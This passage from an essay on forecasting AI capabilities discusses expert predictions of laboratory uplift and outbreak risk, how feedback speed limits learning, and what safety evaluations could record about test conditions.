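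A later survey asked a different mix of people to predict the results of the trial in which novices did laboratory work with or without AI. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that virologists did worst. Their median forecast was that 40% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, while superforecasters expected 16%. The true figure was about 5%. Virologists know the work well but may rarely see complete beginners attempt it alone. The groups were also small, so chance may have played a part.

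The median forecast of a major outbreak in 2028 started at 0.3% again, even though AI had already met the condition that was supposed to raise it to 1.5%. The second group might have given less weight to written tests, or people might answer hypothetical questions differently once the condition has been met. After learning the trial's result, 65 people answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

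Events are unlikely to settle which figure was right. If the annual risk were either 0.3% or 1.5%, it would take about 190 years without an outbreak for the evidence to favour the lower figure by ten to one. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a system in which AI models forecast such risks every week, including how the risks would change if AI progressed faster or slower than expected. The best models are now nearly as accurate as superforecasters on questions whose outcomes become known, but catastrophes are too rare for models or people to learn much from them.

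### Turning time into trials

When a forecast gives an AI "a year" to learn something, the first step is to convert the year into trials. With *k* copies and *w* days per trial, a year allows about 365·k/w trials. It also helps to count rounds, which are trials run one after another so that each can use the last result. A year allows only 365/w rounds, however many copies run.

| Practice | Trials a year | Rounds a year |
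|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies running a ten-minute software test | 53 million | 53,000 |
| Ten laboratory benches with a three-week cycle | 170 | 17 |
| 10,000 conversations at a time, with opinions checked after six months | 20,000 | 2 |
| One campaign in an election held every four years | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The software learner gets about 300,000 times as many trials as the laboratory. Adding benches or testing many samples at once would narrow that gap. With 96 samples per cycle, the ten benches would produce nearly 17,000 results a year, but a learner using them would still have only 17 chances a year to act on the results.

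The calculation leaves out how much a learner gets from each trial. A software test may report only a pass or a fail, while a laboratory measurement can reveal a lot about why something failed. The calculation also leaves out transfer from earlier learning. If a skill took 10,000 laboratory trials to learn from scratch, ten benches would need about 57 years, but if earlier learning reduced the number of trials to 100, they would need only seven months.

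Some trials are also misleading. A forecaster who counted the visible test runs in the AgentSWE experiment as practice would have overestimated the agents' skill.

### Questions to ask about each capability

Eight questions cover most of what the sum leaves out:

1. Can anyone observe success? A recovered key proves that an attack on a cipher worked, but historians may never agree on whether a strategy was wise.
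2. How soon does the result arrive? For persuasion, the answer depends on whether the aim is a reply today or a changed opinion next year.
3. What does an attempt cost, including a failed one? In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Arvind Narayanan suggests that costly errors help explain why AI research tools were more useful than agents that shop online. A bad paragraph in a report is easy to delete.
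4. Can the learner try again from the same starting point?
5. Is the task regular enough for past results to predict future ones?
6. What do the archives contain? Records of failures and randomised trials teach more about how to act than success stories do.
7. What transfers from skills that are easier to practise, and has anyone measured it?
8. Who could build the missing feedback, and do they have the money and a reason to do it?

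The answers can distinguish between skills at which AI looks equally weak today. AI is still poor at designing evaluations of other AI systems, but it may improve quickly because experts can judge a design within days, many past designs are public, and AI companies have the staff and motive to turn those judgements into training. Steering a country through a ten-year conflict has none of these advantages, and no company could create them by spending more.

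### Two opposite errors

One error is to project progress on checkable tasks onto everything else. The opposite error is to treat feedback that is missing today as a permanent barrier. A forecaster can avoid both by estimating three things separately: the chance *f* that somebody builds good feedback for a skill by a certain date, the chance *a* that AI masters the skill if they do, and the chance *b* that it masters the skill anyway. The overall chance is then

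f·a + (1 − f)·b

With *f* at 60%, *a* at 70% and *b* at 10%, the result is 46%. Someone making the first error assumes that feedback makes no difference, sets *b* equal to *a* and gets 70%. Someone making the second sets *f* to zero and gets 10%.

Biology forecasters expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, but they also expected it to help novices in the laboratory far more than it did. Moving all their forecasts earlier, or all of them later, would have corrected one mistake and made the other worse.

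Recent forecasts of general AI progress have more often been too slow than too fast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the boldest scenario, *AI 2027*, had predicted, and later revised the figure to about 75%. These records are a reason to be wary of calling a barrier permanent. But such forecasts are easiest to grade where AI's results are easy to measure, so the records are weaker evidence about the skills in dispute.

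### Signs that should change a forecast

Several public results would be more informative than another record on a mathematics or programming benchmark:

- **A repeat of the novice laboratory trial with current models.** Parry and colleagues' respondents expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in 2026. If 25% did, against 5% without AI, the median respondent would raise the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 to 0.7%.
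- **Success at unfamiliar games and household chores.** Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam by next year, and that can control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil nevertheless puts his median date for full automation at 2040. Beating a game would be stronger evidence if the AI learned it by playing than if developers had trained it on that game.
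- **AI-designed evaluations that researchers choose to use.** METR's staff considered none of the designs in its November tests useful, as Newsroom America reports.
- **Gains from extra time on tasks with delayed feedback.** Britain's AI Security Institute has so far found very few.
- **A grader that an AI built without help, for a skill nobody could previously score.** Its scores would have to match real results that came in later.
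- **Revenue from work that benchmarks don't cover.** Customers have their own ways of judging whether a product helps them. Patel asked Christiano why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. Prices and competition also affect revenue, so this is only a rough guide.

If benchmark scores kept rising for another year or two while all of these stayed flat, forecasters should expect a longer delay between gains in checkable skills and gains in other skills. If several of them moved together, the case for rapid transfer would be much stronger, even if nobody could yet explain how the transfer worked.

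### What safety evaluations could record

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the company reaches it when overall capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

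But if the index of "overall capabilities" consists mainly of tasks with clear answers, AI research could have sped up dramatically while biological or strategic skill had not. Reporting the pace separately for skills with fast, slow and no feedback would show which dangers are arriving sooner. It would also make disagreements easier to settle, because METR's figure depended heavily on how METR analysed the index.

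Evaluations of single models would benefit from the same practice. When a developer reports that a model failed a dangerous task, readers need to know how many attempts it had, how long it could work, whether it saw its results, and whether the developer had trained it on similar tasks. A model that failed after one attempt without seeing its results might succeed after a hundred attempts with a good checker. A success can also overstate what a model could do alone, if the evaluators supplied a checker that it would otherwise lack.

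Developers could also use a record of these conditions to decide when to repeat a test. A cheap automated laboratory or a realistic new simulator could make an old model more dangerous without any change to its weights. If an evaluation recorded "no access to laboratory results", developers would know to repeat it once agents could easily buy those results, which they could not tell from a "fail" alone.
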